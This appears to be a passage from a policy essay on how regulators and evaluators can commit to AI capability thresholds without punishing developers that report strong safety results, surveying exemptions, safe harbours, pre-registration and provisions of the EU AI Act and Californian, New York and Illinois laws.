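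In the two-round example, a five-point limit would let the evaluator raise the standard only from 60 to 65. A developer that can score 80 would face little risk in the second round, and the standard would take six rounds to reach 90. The limit would also slow the response to new information. If a regulator learned that models become dangerous at 40 on some test rather than at 70, it would need six revisions to correct the cut-off. Scores can rise quickly, as they did on OpenAI's capture-the-flag test, where they rose by 49 points in three months.

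Medicare also has hundreds of plans, so each plan's results have little effect on the cut points it will face. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and one company's result could show a regulator what the whole industry can achieve. An AI developer therefore has more reason to hold back than an insurer does.

### Protection for developers that have reported

A standard-setter can exempt models that developers have already reported, so that a stricter threshold applies only to later ones. If the exemption is in a law, developers can ask a court to enforce it, and the dates of tests and releases are usually easy to establish. The exemption protects money that a developer has already spent on a model, but it does little to reduce the ratchet effect, because the developer still expects a stricter standard for its next model. In the two-round example, the tightening affects only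 the second model, so exempting the first changes nothing.

Exemptions also keep older and perhaps more dangerous models in use, and they give companies a reason to release a model just before the rules change. A company could keep updating the exempt model instead of releasing a new one, so the standard-setter would have to decide how much a developer can change a model before the model loses its exemption. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a similar problem with its disclosure rules, and it requires large developers to explain how they decide when they have modified a model substantially. The EU AI Act avoids permanent exemptions by giving developers two extra years to comply for general-purpose models that were already on the market in August 2025.

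A stronger protection would bar the standard-setter from using a developer's result to tighten the rules for that developer, but still let it use the result to tighten them for others. In the two-round example, a developer that reports 80 would then gain 2 in each round. One that reports 60 could face a standard of 90 because a rival had reported 80, and would then end with −5. Every developer that can score 80 would do best by reporting it, whatever it expects the others to do.

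This arrangement would put the most open developers under the mildest rules, even when everyone knows they could do better. It could also drive out developers that showed only 60 because they couldn't do more. If every able developer reported, the evaluator could not raise the standard for any of them, and it would get 160 points from each over the two rounds. That is less than the 170 it would get by tightening after they reported, but more than the 140 it gets when they hide.

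The main difficulty is enforcement. A regulator that has seen a result can't forget it, and can usually find another reason for a rule it wants. American criminal law has a similar problem when witnesses testify under immunity. If prosecutors later charge such a witness, they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. A court could require the same proof from a regulator, but this would be hard to provide if the developer had published the result and everyone in the industry knew it. The bar on using reported results would also need an exception for evidence of danger, so developers would still have a reason to hide such evidence.

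A *safe harbour* protects a developer from legal penalties if it meets certain conditions. The standard-setter can still change the threshold, but a developer that met the old one doesn't become liable for having relied on it. Courts apply the protection when someone sues or a regulator brings a case. If the conditions are too lenient, people harmed by a model may have no way to get compensation.

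California considered a broad safe harbour and then dropped it. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an earlier version of the bill, in which a legal presumption might have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, provides only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Passing an audit therefore gives a developer some evidence for its defence but does not guarantee that the defence will succeed.

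SB 53 contains a narrower protection. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This could help a developer that honestly judges a model to be below a threshold and turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't protect the developer if the threshold is later made stricter.

### Exceptions that an independent body triggers

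If an independent body must confirm a new danger before a threshold changes, the standard-setter can't act on its own judgment alone. A court can enforce the requirement by striking down a change that the body didn't approve. The drawbacks are the expense of the audits and the delay, which could be serious if a model is already in use. A law could reduce the delay by letting the regulator tighten a threshold immediately, with the change lapsing after 90 days unless the body confirmed the danger.

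Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the authorities to a general-purpose model that may pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can then place the model under stricter duties. But it can also do this on its own initiative, so a developer can't count on the panel to restrain the Commission.

An independent body can fail because it depends on the people it is supposed to check. Charnock and colleagues note that many signs of danger are visible only inside a company, so outsiders may have to rely on the company to report them. They want evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and refuse payments that depend on their findings. They also suggest that evaluators could wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. A body that restrains a regulator would need similar protection, because the regulator might otherwise appoint people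 who confirm every danger it claims to have found.

### Thresholds registered before testing

A developer or evaluator can record a threshold before running a test, to show later that it didn't fit the threshold to the result. One tool for this is PRML, which its creator describes in a funding request on Manifund. The tester writes nine details of the planned test in a file, including the threshold, the measure and the dataset. A program turns the file into a short code, and an independent service records the time. Changing even one character would change the code, so anyone can later check whether the tester altered the file.

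The creator claims only that the tool shows the threshold came first, not that the result is correct. The tool also doesn't show that the tester chose the threshold without knowing how the model would perform. A developer could run a test privately, register a convenient threshold and then run the test again. It could also register thresholds of 50, 60 and 70 and later produce only the one that suits it, unless a public register listed all three. Registering a threshold for one test also doesn't prevent anyone from choosing a different one for the next.

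Registering a threshold takes very little effort, but hardly anyone does it. The creator of a tool for registering thresholds read 29 case studies from a Singapore programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. He reports that readers could work out the rule for passing in only three, and that only one gave an explicit number. He is raising money for the tool, so he has an interest in finding that thresholds are missing. One assurance firm told him that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, so the practice may be more common than published reports suggest.

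His own project also shows how thresholds move. He had set a deadline of 1 December 2026 for a test of whether anyone was adopting the tool, but later moved it to 1 February 2027 and added more ways to pass. Both changes loosened the test, and he disclosed them on the same page.

Publishing a method in advance can commit a regulator as well. The Federal Reserve runs a yearly stress test that estimates how much large American banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed long kept many details of its models private, so banks had trouble predicting their requirements. In October 2025, after banking groups sued over the lack of openness, it proposed to publish the models and scenarios for comment, and to invite comment on important model changes before using them.

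Under these proposals, the Fed could still change its models, but it would have to give notice and answer objections. A drawback is that banks could adjust what they own to suit the models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposed the proposals, thought they would weaken the test.

This danger is greater in AI. A bank that prepares for the stress test still has to hold real assets, which its supervisors can examine, but training a model on published questions may not make it any safer. An AI evaluator could instead publish the cut-off score and how it is calculated, and draw the questions at random from a private list. Developers would then know the standard, but they would have to trust that the questions hadn't become harder.

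### What AI laws fix and what they leave open

A law can make a promise more binding than a company policy can, but the AI laws passed so far mostly cover changes developers make to their own thresholds.

| Law | What it fixes | What can change, and who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | The Commission can change the number |
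| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must define risk tiers and review their frameworks | Each signatory chooses and revises its own tiers |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it | Developers can change their thresholds; only the Legislature can change who is covered |
| California's SB 813 | A state agency must set criteria for recognised AI auditors | The agency must review the criteria regularly |
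| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework | Developers mostly choose their own thresholds |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers must publish a framework and hire a yearly auditor | Developers' own frameworks can change |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can revoke this power, and they normally have three months to object before a change takes effect. Developers therefore get some notice, but a training run can last longer than three months.

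The ratchet effect should be weak for this threshold, because how much computing power a developer uses reveals little about how safe the developer could make a model. But the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and benchmark results are among the criteria. The developer of such a model may therefore have a reason not to publish a high score.

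The Code of Practice leaves more to developers. A signatory must explain revisions to its safety framework and send them to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't need permission to make them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes a log of changes and commits a developer to review its framework at least once a year, and earlier if a material change could make the framework inadequate. A model reaches the template's example cyber threshold if it can solve half of a set of security challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe this threshold and that developers can choose another.

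California's SB 53 legally binds large developers to the promises in their published frameworks for as long as those promises remain there. If a developer ignores its published threshold, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. The law also protects certain employees who report violations, which matters because outsiders may never learn that a company ignored a test result.

However, the developer can avoid a violation by changing the framework first. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the law doesn't require the justification to be good. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". A developer could treat a small change in how it calculates a score as immaterial, even if the change moved a model across the cut-off. And because OpenAI keeps its legal framework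 separate from its Preparedness Framework, a change to the Preparedness Framework may not trigger the duty to publish.

California has been more cautious about letting officials revise the thresholds in its AI law, SB 53. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered. Lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year from 2027, and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

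The department must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this. These are sensible tests for any revision, but the department's yearly recommendations concern only who is covered, not capability thresholds. Having to pass a new law makes sudden tightening less likely, though it also slows the response to a real danger. One legislature also can't stop the next from changing the rules.

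New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but also creates a state office to assess large developers. The office's reports could draw attention to a developer that has loosened its thresholds. The yearly audit under Illinois' SB 315 could catch a company that had ignored its threshold, but checking compliance doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the threshold was right or the company had a good reason to change it.

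SB 813 sets standards for the auditors themselves. An earlier version would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law gives a state agency the narrower job of recognising qualified auditors, who propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency has until 2028 to write the criteria and must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for outside assessments, but the law doesn't require any developer to undergo one.

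None of the provisions above guarantees developers that a good safety result won't lead to a stricter rule. They do more to protect the public from developers that loosen their thresholds, mostly by requiring those developers to explain the change.

### Terms for evaluators inside a company

A contract can bind an evaluator and a developer before either knows what an assessment will find. Charnock and colleagues propose that the two agree in advance on access to systems and staff, the handling of sensitive information, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection. They recommend that evaluators see what the developer's own risk assessors can see and ask for more if they need it. They also recommend that a developer that refuses such a request have to give a specific reason.

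The contract would include a safe harbour clause, in which the developer promises not to sue the evaluator over good-faith testing within the agreed limits. The evaluator would then have less reason to avoid difficult tests or soften its conclusions. Either side could go to court if the other broke the contract, which is an advantage over a chief executive's public promise. The contract would take up lawyers' and employees' time on both sides, and they might disagree about whether a particular request for access was necessary.

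They could also agree in advance on what would prompt a new assessment, such as a large increase in a model's capabilities, a serious incident or a change in how the developer monitors its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that chooses when to be assessed may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. Agreeing in advance makes this harder, although the developer still has to report that one of these events has occurred.

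Some contracts give the developer too much control over what is published. The terms of METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's agents let OpenAI remove any non-public information from the report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but if the developer used it, the public would learn only the purpose and dates of the assessment.

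Evaluators with this kind of access could help enforce the other commitments by checking whether a developer registered its cut-off score before testing or changed a test after seeing a poor result. Charnock and colleagues suggest that these evaluators could also verify future agreements to slow AI development, including checkpoints based on what models can do.

The proposed terms don't cover what happens to a threshold after the evaluator reports its findings. The evaluator could also promise in the contract not to use a developer's good results to argue for a stricter standard for that developer. Such a promise from METR would not bind a regulator that could change the threshold. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, and acknowledge that this may make developers less willing to give evaluators access.
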